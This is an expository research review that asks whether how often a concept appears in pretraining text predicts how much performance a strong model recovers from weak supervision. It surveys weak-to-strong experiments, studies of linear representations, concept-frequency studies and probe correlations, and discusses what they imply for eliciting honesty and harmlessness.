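# Testing whether pretraining prevalence predicts weak-to-strong recovery across tasks

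## The hypothesis and the experiment it concerns

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable model trained on a less capable model's answers to a task often ends up better at the task than its teacher. The size of the improvement varies greatly from task to task, and nobody has a settled explanation why. One candidate explanation is that weak teaching works well for concepts that come up often in the text from which the capable model first learned language, and badly for concepts that hardly appear there.

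Language models get their abilities in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous collection of unlabelled text called the corpus. The network learns grammar, facts and much else because they help it predict. In finetuning, the developer trains the network further on a far smaller set of examples of one task, each paired with the desired answer, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Finetuning can teach a model something new, but often it seems mainly to bring out an ability the model already gained in pretraining. Researchers call this eliciting the ability.

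### The 2023 experiment

In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) simulated a problem that did not yet exist, in which people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check. Their experiment used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

For each task, the team finetuned three models. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model finetuned on correct labels for one part of the data. The team then ran it on a separate part and kept its predictions, mistakes included, as "weak labels". The strong student is a larger pretrained model finetuned on those weak labels. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model, finetuned on correct labels to show what that model can do when good labels are available. All the models started as pretrained relatives of GPT-4, and their pretraining compute spanned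 seven orders of magnitude.

Training rewards the student for agreeing with the weak labels, including their errors, so with unlimited data it should end up as a perfect copy of its supervisor. Burns and colleagues still had a reason to hope it would outperform the supervisor. If the student, a large model, already represents the task well from pretraining, the weak labels only have to indicate which task is intended.

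To score the outcome the team defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

All three scores come from test items with correct answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, the student has closed 10 of them, and PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a student that falls below its supervisor gets a negative score. PGR has faults, especially when the gap is small, but most of the literature reports it.

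### How recovery differed by task

The figures that follow are for naive finetuning, which means training on the weak labels with no added technique. They are three years old and come from models that current systems have overtaken, so the spread between tasks now matters more than any single percentage.

The team converted 22 standard language datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar topics, to binary classification. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Recovery increased with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

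In the chess task, the models had to give the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, the opposite of the language result.

Recovery was lowest on reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred, and developers use it to train assistants such as ChatGPT. On OpenAI's comparison data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

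Some of this contrast could come from the training recipe. Burns and colleagues trained the language students for two passes over their data, with early stopping based on held-out weak labels. They trained the chess students for five passes and the reward models for one, without early stopping. Students tend to start copying their supervisor's errors if they train for too long. Burns and colleagues estimated that stopping at the ideal moment would have raised PGR in reward modelling by about 5 percentage points. Reward modelling would still be far behind the language tasks, so the recipe is unlikely to explain all of the contrast.

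Later work found similar results. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used a small Qwen model to supervise Llama 3 8B with the same recipe for every dataset. PGR was above zero on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement, but it varied widely between them. In mathematics, the answer format seems to matter too. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), students that wrote out their reasoning on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored 27.2% against their teacher's 23.8%, with a ceiling of 33.2%. When the models had to answer directly, the students did worse than their teachers. The mathematics and its share of the pretraining text were the same in both conditions. As of September 2026, the literature review in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still describes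 weak supervision as typically recovering only part of the gap.

### From corpus to recovery

Burns and colleagues left the differences unexplained. Their open problems include why language tasks did so much better than reward modelling and "What makes a concept easy or hard to elicit?" Their working intuition was salience, which they said still lacked a good definition. Roughly, salience is how readily training can draw a concept out of a model's internal representations, which are the patterns of numbers the network computes as it processes text.

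A supervisor that marks a review positive whenever it contains the word "great" produces labels that fit this rule perfectly but fit true sentiment only fairly well. A student trained on these labels may still learn to predict sentiment, because it already represents sentiment well and sentiment explains most of the labels. EleutherAI compares this to Bayesian reasoning, in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule but the student starts with a higher prior on true sentiment. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical model of this kind, in which weak labels elicit a feature that the strong model had already acquired in pretraining.

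The prevalence hypothesis carries the explanation one step further back, to the corpus:

more text about a concept → a more salient representation of it → more recovery from weak labels

Prevalence here means how often the concept occurs in the pretraining text, as a count or as a share of the whole. It is a property of the corpus, unlike salience, which is a property of the model. The first arrow, from prevalence to salience, has some intuitive support. A network trained on many product reviews can predict them better if it tracks whether the reviewer is pleased, and Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on online reviews made sentiment salient inside a language model. They also raised PGR in reward modelling by first training the student on unlabelled text from the task, which fits the chain, though the extra text may have helped in other ways.

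Either arrow could fail without the other. The first, from prevalence to salience, could fail because a concept might be so common that further text adds nothing to its salience, or might appear often but in forms too scattered for the network to connect. The second, from salience to recovery, could fail because the strong model's choice between the truth and the supervisor's mistake presumably depends on how salient each is, and a corpus full of human errors can make both salient. Burns and colleagues worry that future models will represent human behaviour so well that they can easily imitate a human supervisor's mistakes, a failure that experiments with small-model supervisors may understate. A concept that people often write about, and often get wrong, could then have high prevalence and poor recovery.

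### Leakage

Prevalence also needs to be distinguished from leakage, which occurs when the pretraining text contains the test items themselves or close restatements with their answers. A corpus with a million pages about photosynthesis has a high prevalence of photosynthesis, but it has leakage only if one of those pages includes a question later used to test the model, along with its answer. The two tend to rise together because a topic with more pages has more chances of including the test question, so a study that counted only topics could mistake one for the other.

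Burns and colleagues raised a broader version of this problem, which they called "pretraining leakage". Their models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the 22 datasets, were very likely in the corpus in some form. Eliciting such abilities may therefore be artificially easy. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in human text, and it might be harder to elicit with weak labels. They said this difference could make their results too optimistic.

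They ran one experiment without this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were linear classifiers on top of DINO vision models, which were pretrained without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The better of the two DINO models reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, a PGR of 41.5%. So recovery does not require pretraining on the answers. But the experiment does not show whether prevalence matters, because an unlabeled image collection can still contain thousands of pictures of dogs.

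Prevalence can matter even after researchers reduce the overlap between pretraining data and test sets. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Removing the pretraining samples most similar to the test sets lowered overall performance substantially, but a concept's frequency still predicted how well the models handled it. The study used no weak supervisor, so its result concerns what models learn in pretraining and doesn't show whether prevalence predicts recovery.

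### Why the answer matters for honesty and harmlessness

The 2023 work was originally meant to improve safety. Burns and colleagues hoped that people could one day use weak supervision to elicit judgements such as whether a statement is true, a plan endangers human lives, or a piece of code hides a backdoor. Their plan assumes that the concepts people care about will be natural enough to a future model to be elicited, which they list as an assumption that still needs checking.

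Most of the encouraging evidence comes from capabilities that are well covered in written text, such as reading comprehension, everyday physics and school science. If prevalence drives recovery, success on these capabilities is a poor guide to concepts that people seldom write about, and a method could do well on every familiar benchmark but fail on the trait that matters. If prevalence has little effect, this reason for doubt goes away, but others remain.

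People write about honesty and harmlessness constantly, but the concepts that a safety researcher wants may differ from the ones common in the corpus. Burns and colleagues define honesty as a model reporting what it believes to be true, as distinct from what is true. Text about human liars is plentiful, but text in which a language model's statements recognisably differ from its own beliefs must be much scarcer. Similarly, a corpus may discuss poison and weapons at length and contain almost nothing about harms that only a superhuman system could foresee. The measured prevalence would change by a large factor depending on which version of the concept is counted.

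There is little direct evidence on such traits. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) found that some trustworthiness properties pass from weak models to strong ones, but only to a limited extent under naive finetuning. Adding explicit trustworthiness terms to the training improved the transfer significantly. Reward modelling, where recovery was lowest in 2023, is also the setting closest to how developers shape an assistant's conduct. Neither result involved corpus counts, so neither shows that rarity caused the limited transfer.

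The answer would also help developers decide where to put their effort. If prevalence drives recovery, a developer could add text about an important concept before pretraining, or at least use the corpus to identify which concepts need extra checking. A developer would do better to work on the supervisor if its errors drive recovery.

### Rival explanations of the task differences

Task difficulty is the simplest alternative explanation for differences in recovery. A weak supervisor tends to be right on easy items and wrong on hard ones, so the student gets reliable labels only on the easy part of the task. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with entirely correct labels. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before the training, or slightly worse. A hard task could therefore show poor recovery even if its subject appears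 often in the pretraining corpus.

Tasks also differ in how noisy their labels are. Supervisors are less accurate on some tasks than on others, and in reward modelling even the "correct" labels are human preferences, which vary between raters. But the number of errors alone is a poor predictor of recovery. When the OpenAI team flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels they had trained on, because random errors contain no pattern to learn.

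Of the rival explanations, the structure of the errors has the best experimental support. Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same accuracy, placing the errors on random items, on the longest prompts, or on items where the ceiling model was most confidently right. Recovery varied widely. In an extreme case, they appended the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, which made it trivial to copy, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The corpus, the concepts and the accuracy of the labels had not changed, so prevalence cannot be the only thing that affects recovery. The manipulation was artificial, though, and doesn't show how much of the natural variation between tasks comes from the structure of the errors.

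*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for linear learners, a supervisor's value depends on the errors that survive the student's learning process. In one example, the supervisors in two different worlds have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisor's large mistakes fall in a direction the student can represent. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a related account, in which the student picks up the supervisor's mistakes that its own main representations can express. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks instead at complementary knowledge and tests whether the similarity of supervisor and student predicts the gain in advance, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the 2023 language tasks.

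These accounts do not rule out the prevalence hypothesis, and some of them might explain how prevalence affects recovery. A rare concept is likely to be hard for the supervisor as well as weakly represented in the student, and the supervisor's errors on it may follow simple patterns that the student can easily copy. Rare concepts would then show low recovery even if the student's representation of them had no effect. A correlation between corpus counts and PGR would not be enough to determine whether low recovery came from the supervisor's errors or the student's weak representation.

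### No direct test so far

Outsiders cannot compute even that correlation from the 2023 results. OpenAI replaced the dataset names in its plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot match the recovery results to tasks. It also has not released the pretraining corpus, so they cannot measure how prevalent each task was in it.

Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no study that relates a concept's frequency in the pretraining corpus to the performance a student recovers from weak labels. Five searches covered the preprint server arXiv: concept frequency together with PGR, pretraining data and salience, corpus counts and weak labels, predictors of PGR across tasks, and all weak-to-strong papers since August 2026. Another covered the general web. No search specifically targeted forums or news sites, so an informal attempt may exist.

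Three closely related papers compare word or concept statistics with what a model can do: *LECAT* (2026), on how models learn categories; *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026); and *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026), on metaphor detection. Their results are mixed, and none uses a weak supervisor.

The closest prior work is *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran the weak-to-strong experiment on hundreds of checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through pretraining, from the open Pythia and OLMo families. Early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. As pretraining went on, the models began to succeed fairly abruptly, and their success correlated with how far they encoded concepts as straight-line directions in their internal activity, which is one way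 of measuring salience. But a later checkpoint has seen more text about nearly everything, so the comparison shows that more pretraining helps, but not whether a single model recovers concepts better when it has seen more text about them.

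## What corpus frequency predicts about a model, and where it fails

The older evidence for the first link in the prevalence hypothesis, from prevalence to salience, concerns accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that models did better on numerical problems whose terms were common in the pretraining text, and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models were more likely to know facts that came up more often in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same relationship across languages. The relationship appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger over the study's six checkpoints.

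Accuracy is only indirect evidence of salience, though. A model might reach the right answer through a complicated computation that would be hard to elicit with weak labels. To test the first link, a researcher has to look at the representation itself.

### Linear representations of facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did this for simple facts. Each fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital city) and an object (Paris). They started with 25 factual relations from an existing dataset and dropped one because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They studied OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public, and the older GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and learned from a public corpus called the Pile. For the OLMo models they could reconstruct the training text in order, so they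 knew how often each subject and object had appeared together by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

Their measure of the representation is the linear relational embedding. Suppose a model reads "Miles Davis plays the" and predicts "trumpet". Partway through its layers, the model has a list of numbers, or vector, at the position of the name. Call it s. At the last layer it has another vector, o, from which it picks the next word. The layers between them carry out a complicated nonlinear computation, o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt. A linear relational embedding replaces all of this with

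o ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. If the replacement works, the model is in effect applying one simple rule for "plays the instrument" to everyone in the relation.

The team estimated W by computing J, the Jacobian matrix of F, for each of eight example subjects and averaging the eight matrices. J measures how o responds to small changes in s. The vector b is the average of F(s, c) − Js over the same examples. The examples worked about equally well whether or not the model answered them correctly, so the team could use the same eight at every checkpoint, including early ones where the model got few answers right.

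One check is whether Ws + b gives the same next word as the full model. This is too easy to pass early in training, when a model may predict the same word for almost everything. Merullo and colleagues preferred a second check, the causality score, which tests the embedding by intervening in the model. They used W in reverse to find the change to the Miles Davis vector that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", the answer for another musician, then made that change and ran the rest of the model. The causality score is the share of such edits that switch the prediction as intended. A score near 1 means the straight-line rule describes something the model uses.

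Causality correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together (r = 0.82) than with counts of the subject alone (r = 0.66) or the object alone (r = 0.59). This makes sense because a corpus can mention France and Paris often without ever connecting them.

### The frequency threshold

The relationship looked more like a threshold than a steady increase. Merullo and colleagues considered a relation's representation nearly perfectly linear if its causality score was above 0.9. Relations consistently reached this level once their subjects and objects had co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Some relations formed good linear representations with fewer co-occurrences, so reaching these counts seems closer to sufficient than necessary.

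The threshold held regardless of when in pretraining a relation crossed it. At 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through, OLMo already had robust linear representations of the relations that were common enough by then. In the checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues, later checkpoints had seen more text about everything. That is less of a problem here because the count mattered even among relations in the same checkpoint. But the relations people write about most, such as those between countries and cities, may also be the easiest to represent linearly.

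If thresholds like these apply to the concepts in weak-to-strong experiments, prevalence should matter mainly in a middle range of frequencies. With OLMo-1B as the supervisor and OLMo-7B as the student, both models would represent a relation well at 50,000 co-occurrences, but neither would do so reliably at 50. At 2,000, the student would probably have a clean linear representation and the supervisor might not, so the student's advantage would be largest there. A study that fitted one straight line through all its tasks could miss this. The prediction extrapolates from three models, which Merullo and colleagues say are too few to establish that larger models need less exposure.

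OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but causality for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average in the entire corpus. The model could evidently recall many of these facts without storing them as one linear rule. At one point during training, the relation between foods and their countries showed the opposite pattern, with a causality of 65% and an accuracy of 42%. By the end of training the two measures were within 11% of each other on average, so such cases are unusual. Still, a concept like star constellations would make a good test of the hypothesis, because its strong ceiling could be high while its salience, at least on this measure, is low.

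Merullo and colleagues also tested the reverse prediction by training a regression to estimate how often a term appeared in the corpus from the quality of the language model's linear embeddings and the model's confidence in its answers. For objects in relations left out of the regression's training data, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. A regression fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J came that close 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that used only confidence and accuracy. In principle, researchers could use this method to estimate how often terms appear in a corpus that has not been released.

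The individual estimates are rough, however. The regression estimated that "Princess Diana" appeared 5,826 times in GPT-J's corpus when given Prince William, but only 131 times when given Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094. The regression was also barely better than guessing the average at predicting how often a particular subject and object co-occurred. The 0.82 correlation describes whole relations, so using it for single facts would be risky.

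The study shows only a correlation. Merullo and colleagues did not pretrain the models again with different amounts of text about a relation, and they say they cannot draw causal conclusions. Their main analysis also leaves out relations that are not factual, such as the association models make between pilots and men. "Pilot" does not map to "man" in the way that "France" maps to "Paris", so there is no obvious pair of words to count.

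In an appendix, the team also tested eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, and found a correlation of 0.42. They warn that the counts may be poor here. One of the pairs is "researching history" and "historian", and a text can explain what a historian does without using both phrases. Eight relations are too few to show that frequency matters less for commonsense knowledge. If each relation counts as one independent observation, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9 for the commonsense correlation and 0.6 to 0.9 for the factual one.

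### Criteria for judging text

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, studied concepts much closer to the ones in weak-to-strong tasks and found no such relationship. They took 1,270 criteria from public rubrics, style guides and community guidelines in eight domains, including humour, creative writing and peer review. Each criterion describes a quality that a text may have, such as active voice, coherent worldbuilding or a joke that ends in surprise.

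Fourteen models from five families, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, labelled texts for each criterion. The team gave every model a capability score based on 240 simple judgements that a program can check. For each criterion, they fitted a curve showing how a model's agreement with the consensus of the other models rises with capability. For 884 criteria, agreement was still rising among the most capable models. For 321, agreement had reached the level that the best models achieve on mechanical rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. For the remaining 65, it had levelled off below that.

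If frequent concepts are easier to acquire, models should need less capability to handle them. To test this, Spangher and colleagues counted how often each content word and each pair of adjacent content words in the criteria's names appeared in Dolma, then averaged the base-10 logarithms of the counts. The averages for the three groups were almost the same: 6.11 for the rising criteria, 5.99 for those that had reached the reference level and 5.94 for those that had levelled off. A typical term therefore appeared about 1.3 million times in the first group and 0.9 million times in the last.

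The group averages are the weaker part of the evidence because membership of the smallest group is unstable. When the team refitted the curves on each half of the test texts, only 15 of the 65 levelled-off criteria stayed in the group both times. The test across all 1,270 criteria avoids this problem. It uses the capability level at the midpoint of each criterion's curve as the point of acquisition, and the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between this level and name frequency. The pooled correlation within domains was +0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.022 to +0.088, which includes zero and allows only a tiny effect in the predicted direction. Among single domains, the correlation was negative for press releases (−0.18) but positive for creative writing (+0.12) and humour (+0.13).

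A second test used 37 criteria for which the team could estimate how capable a model must be to apply each one from its name alone. They decided beforehand that a correlation of −0.35 or stronger, with an interval below zero in both the Llama and Qwen families, would count as support. None of the 12 versions of the analysis came close to meeting this standard, and most estimates were slightly positive.

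Spangher and colleagues conclude that "nothing we measured in pretraining predicts which concepts a model internalizes". That is accurate, but their measurements were narrow. "Active voice" scored 7.25 on their scale, equivalent to about 18 million occurrences per term, and most sentences that contain "active" or "voice" have nothing to do with grammar. They acknowledge that counting the words in a concept's name confuses common English words with exposure to the concept. They left a co-occurrence count, the measure that worked best for Merullo and colleagues, to future work. They also had to use Dolma as a stand-in because the 14 models' actual pretraining corpora are not available.

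The outcome also differs from the factual study's, because "acquisition" here means a level of capability across 14 models rather than a point in one model's training. Because the score is agreement with other models, a criterion that every model misreads in the same way would look well learned. The team tried to follow the criteria through the checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2 7B, but the checkpoints performed at about chance even on the mechanical rules, so they could not serve as a test.

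### Verbs used as metaphors

*Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* has a similar mismatch between the words counted and the concept learned. Its task was to decide whether a verb in a sentence is used literally or metaphorically, as when a committee "absorbed" a cost. The researchers finetuned RoBERTa, an older language model, after removing every training example for 30 chosen verbs, and compared these verbs with 30 others that stayed in the training data.

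On the held-out verbs, the model had an F1 score of 0.672, where random guessing gives about 0.5. Its scores on individual verbs did not correlate significantly with how common the verbs are in English (ρ = −0.127, p = 0.504). The frequencies came from a general word list because RoBERTa's corpus statistics were unavailable. With 30 verbs, the data are compatible with a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.2, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

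The model did just as well (0.681) when the researchers masked the held-out verb, so it had been relying on the rest of the sentence. The frequency of "break" or "share" was therefore unlikely to predict much. Performance depended on the model's familiarity with the kinds of context in which people use words figuratively. Such contexts may be common in the corpus, but counting verbs does not measure how common they are.

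Frequency did correlate moderately with performance on the verbs that appeared in finetuning (ρ = 0.420, p = 0.021), where the model scored 0.817. The researchers suggest that common verbs are easier to finetune on. Weak-to-strong training is a form of finetuning, so this result may be the more relevant of the two, although the labels here were correct. A word's frequency may affect how much a model gains from labelled examples of that word, even when it has no visible effect on how well the model generalizes to other words.

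### How the text expresses the concept

The kind of text about a concept might also matter more than the amount. *LECAT* tests whether models adjust the association between a category and a feature to the context, using 199 pairs such as lemons and yellow. For example, a model should judge an aeroplane with strong engines more likely to be fast than aeroplanes in general, and one with broken engines less likely. The paper compares the scores of ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3 with statistics from each family's pretraining corpus.

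The correlations were weak, and only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The first was between the score and pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two terms appear together than they would by chance. It was about zero in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters and rose to 0.13 in the largest Pythia model. The second was between the score and the share of passages in which the context strengthens the association, such as a line about cooks bringing in charcoal to keep the ovens hot. This correlation was 0.16 in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

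Pairs tended to score worse when the corpus simply repeated the association, though the trend was not significant. For example, the claim that blueberries are rich in antioxidants was among the lowest-scoring pairs. The two terms are strongly associated in the corpus, but two thirds of the sampled passages simply assert the connection. The models may have memorised the sentence without learning when it applies.

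To separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its type, the researchers trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on simple children's stories. They inserted text about two invented categories: "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. Every run included this text at the same rate and differed only in how the text linked each category to its trait. A mixture of repetition, individual examples, exceptions and explanatory contexts gave the best overall score, with 0.51 of the comparisons in the right order. Repetition alone scored 0.039 lower and exceptions alone 0.104 lower.

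Those differences are modest, and 0.51 is about chance level. The separate comparisons show much larger effects. After training on repetition alone, the model kept the association despite irrelevant details 90% of the time, but a strengthening context raised its confidence only 3% of the time. After training on explanatory contexts, those figures were 35% and 62%. So two corpora with the same amount of text about a concept can teach a model quite different things about it. The experiment used a tiny model and two invented facts, but it is the only one of these studies that supports a causal claim, because it is the only one in which researchers controlled the text.

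### Does the difference lie in the names?

These results may be compatible because text about a fact usually names it, while text that demonstrates an abstract criterion often doesn't. Text about the capital of France almost always contains "France" and "Paris", so counting those words gives a good estimate of how often the fact comes up. Text that shows a model what coherent worldbuilding looks like is mostly fiction, which rarely contains the phrase "coherent worldbuilding". If so, frequency matters for both kinds of concept but is easy to measure only for facts.

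In the factual study, even crude counts of single terms correlated with causality at around 0.6. Spangher and colleagues also counted single terms, along with adjacent pairs, but found a correlation of almost exactly zero. The failure to count co-occurrences is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. A more plausible reason is that "Miles Davis" nearly always refers to the musician, whereas "voice" seldom refers to grammar.

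Other evidence seems to count against the idea that diffuse criteria are the problem. Spangher and colleagues compared 886 compact criteria, such as mechanical checks and specific writing techniques, with 384 more diffuse ones. After adjusting for name frequency, they found no difference in how early the two kinds were acquired (p = 0.75).

But this comparison tests whether compact criteria are acquired earlier than diffuse ones of equal frequency, whereas the reconciliation predicts that frequency is a better predictor among criteria whose names identify them. Testing that would mean calculating the correlation between frequency and acquisition level separately for the two groups, preferably after sorting the criteria by how reliably the name marks the concept, since a criterion can be easy to check and still have a vague name. The team recorded the frequency and acquisition level of every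 criterion, so this would need no new model runs.

Saturation could also explain the null result, without hidden concepts. The terms in the criteria's names typically appear around a million times, while the thresholds for facts were a few thousand co-occurrences. These counts are not directly comparable, but if nearly all the criteria are well past the point where more text helps, differences in frequency would predict nothing. None of the averages that Spangher and colleagues report is as low as the 21 co-occurrences for the star constellations. Saturation could also affect the metaphor study, whose held-out verbs include common ones such as "make", "go" and "find".

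The two explanations predict different results from a better count, such as the number of passages that a classifier recognises as showing the quality. If names are bad markers, the better count should reveal a correlation among the same 1,270 criteria. If the problem is saturation, it would still show no correlation unless the researchers added criteria that are truly rare.

### Honesty and harmlessness

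Honesty is more like active voice than like the capital of France, because a text can be an example of honesty or dishonesty without naming either. The word "honest" is common, but it often appears in phrases like "to be honest", which are little evidence of whether the speaker believes what follows. A story in which a dealer knows a car has bad brakes and tells the buyer it runs perfectly is a clear example of dishonesty, but it may not contain any word for it. Comparing recovery on honesty with the frequency of "honest" would therefore repeat the weakest part of the criteria study, and finding no relationship would provide almost no evidence about the prevalence hypothesis.

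Harmlessness depends partly on facts whose terms can be counted in a corpus, such as which household chemicals produce a toxic gas when mixed. The threshold results might well apply to those facts. Harmlessness also depends on judging whether a particular reply would help someone hurt another person, and that judgement has no fixed pair of terms to count. A model could therefore represent the chemistry cleanly but the judgement poorly.

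A few criteria in the study by Spangher and colleagues are fairly close to these traits. Two of them, "accuracy, verification and transparency" in news and "professional, civil, constructive tone" in peer review, were among the 65 that levelled off. Rare vocabulary is not a good explanation for the levelling off, because the names of the criteria in that group are nearly as common as the names of the rest. But the group's membership is so unstable that either criterion could drop out if the analysis were repeated.

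The category experiments matter to anyone hoping to improve elicitation by adding text. At least 50 of the 199 pairs in *LECAT* are stereotypes about nationality or gender, and the link between "Japanese" and "hardworking" was among the three lowest-scoring pairs in both model families. The models were bad at adjusting the association to context, which is what keeps a stereotype from becoming a harmful judgement about an individual. If the results from invented categories carry over, a developer who added a million copies of the statement that assistants should be honest might reinforce little more than the statement itself. Varied cases would probably help more, such as a doctor who delivers bad news, an actor who speaks lines nobody takes as sincere, or a witness who says something false but believes it.

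## Whether a clearer internal representation brings more recovery

Even if varied text gives a model a clear representation of honesty, the prevalence hypothesis holds only if weak labels also recover more of the gap on concepts the student represents clearly than on those it represents vaguely.

Researchers usually measure clarity with a linear probe. They run the model on labelled examples, record its activations, and train a linear classifier to predict the answer from them, without changing the model's weights. If such a simple classifier does well, the activations must already contain the answer in an accessible form.

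### Probes before and after weak training

Burns and colleagues tested this on a subset of their language tasks. With correct labels, a probe on the last layer of the pretrained model averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model averaged 82%. So for most tasks, the last layer does not represent the full solution linearly. They then finetuned the model on weak labels before training a probe on correct ones. That probe averaged 78%, closing 60% of the gap to full finetuning with correct labels.

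So training on partly wrong labels made the truth easier to read from the model. This fits the idea that weak labels draw out a concept the student already has. It also means salience changes during weak-to-strong training, so a probe on the pretrained model may miss some of the salience that matters.

The 78% does not measure recovery, though, because the final probe used correct labels that a weak supervisor could not have supplied. The students' own answers after weak finetuning were noticeably less accurate. Some of the rise may also come from the last layer adapting to classification in general, which a control with shuffled labels could have tested. These figures are also averages over tasks, so they cannot show whether tasks with better probes have higher PGR, as the second link predicts.

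The team's reward-modelling students that first trained on the task's unlabelled text come closer to testing the link between salience and recovery. Their PGR rose by roughly 10–20%, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. But the team did not probe these models, so we don't know whether salience rose. The students may also have learned something new from the text, because some of its replies came from humans or stronger models.

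### The checkpoint correlations

The checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues provides the most extensive evidence, covering 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. Both tasks were reward modelling. One used single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, and the other used CAI-Harmless, which covers harmlessness. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. The team trained every student for one pass over the training data and averaged the results over five random seeds.

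For Pythia, roughly the first 15 checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. On both tasks the students' accuracy later settled into fluctuations.

The team also trained linear probes on the checkpoints' activations, using four fifths of each set for training and the rest for testing. They compared the accuracy of the last-layer probe with the accuracy of the weakly trained student over the first 50 checkpoints. They used evaluation loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, as an alternative predictor. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy explained by a straight-line fit on the predictor, and Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the checkpoints. The correlations for loss are negative because a lower loss is better.

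| Model and task | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the probe predicts weak-to-strong performance substantially better than loss does. This is right for Pythia, but the results for OLMo are mixed. On helpfulness, the two have practically the same R². On harmlessness, the probe has the higher R², but loss has the stronger rank correlation.

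### Other reasons for the correlation

Probe accuracy and student accuracy both rise early in pretraining and then level off, and any two quantities that do this will correlate. If one quantity closes 20% of the remaining distance to its final level at each checkpoint and an unrelated one closes 10%, their R² over 50 checkpoints is 0.89, about as high as the best value in the table. The study's very small p-values (down to about 10⁻²⁵) don't resolve this problem, because they assume that successive checkpoints of one training run are independent observations.

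Loss also improves with training but usually predicted recovery less well than the probe did, which is partial evidence that the correlation between probe quality and recovery reflects more than a shared upward trend. But loss may have predicted less well only because its curve has a different shape. The plateau would give a better test, because the shared trend is gone there and one could check whether checkpoints with unusually good probes also make unusually good students. The reported correlations leave out the last 104 Pythia checkpoints and the last 267 OLMo checkpoints, where most of the plateau lies.

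Another difficulty is that the outcome was accuracy rather than PGR. The strong ceiling also rises during pretraining, so a student can become more accurate while recovering a smaller share of the gap. Something similar happened in the AlexNet experiment by Burns and colleagues. The students and ceilings there were both linear probes, so the ceiling also measures how clearly each DINO model represents the image classes.

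| Student | Ceiling (probe on correct labels) | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Gain over AlexNet (56.6%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

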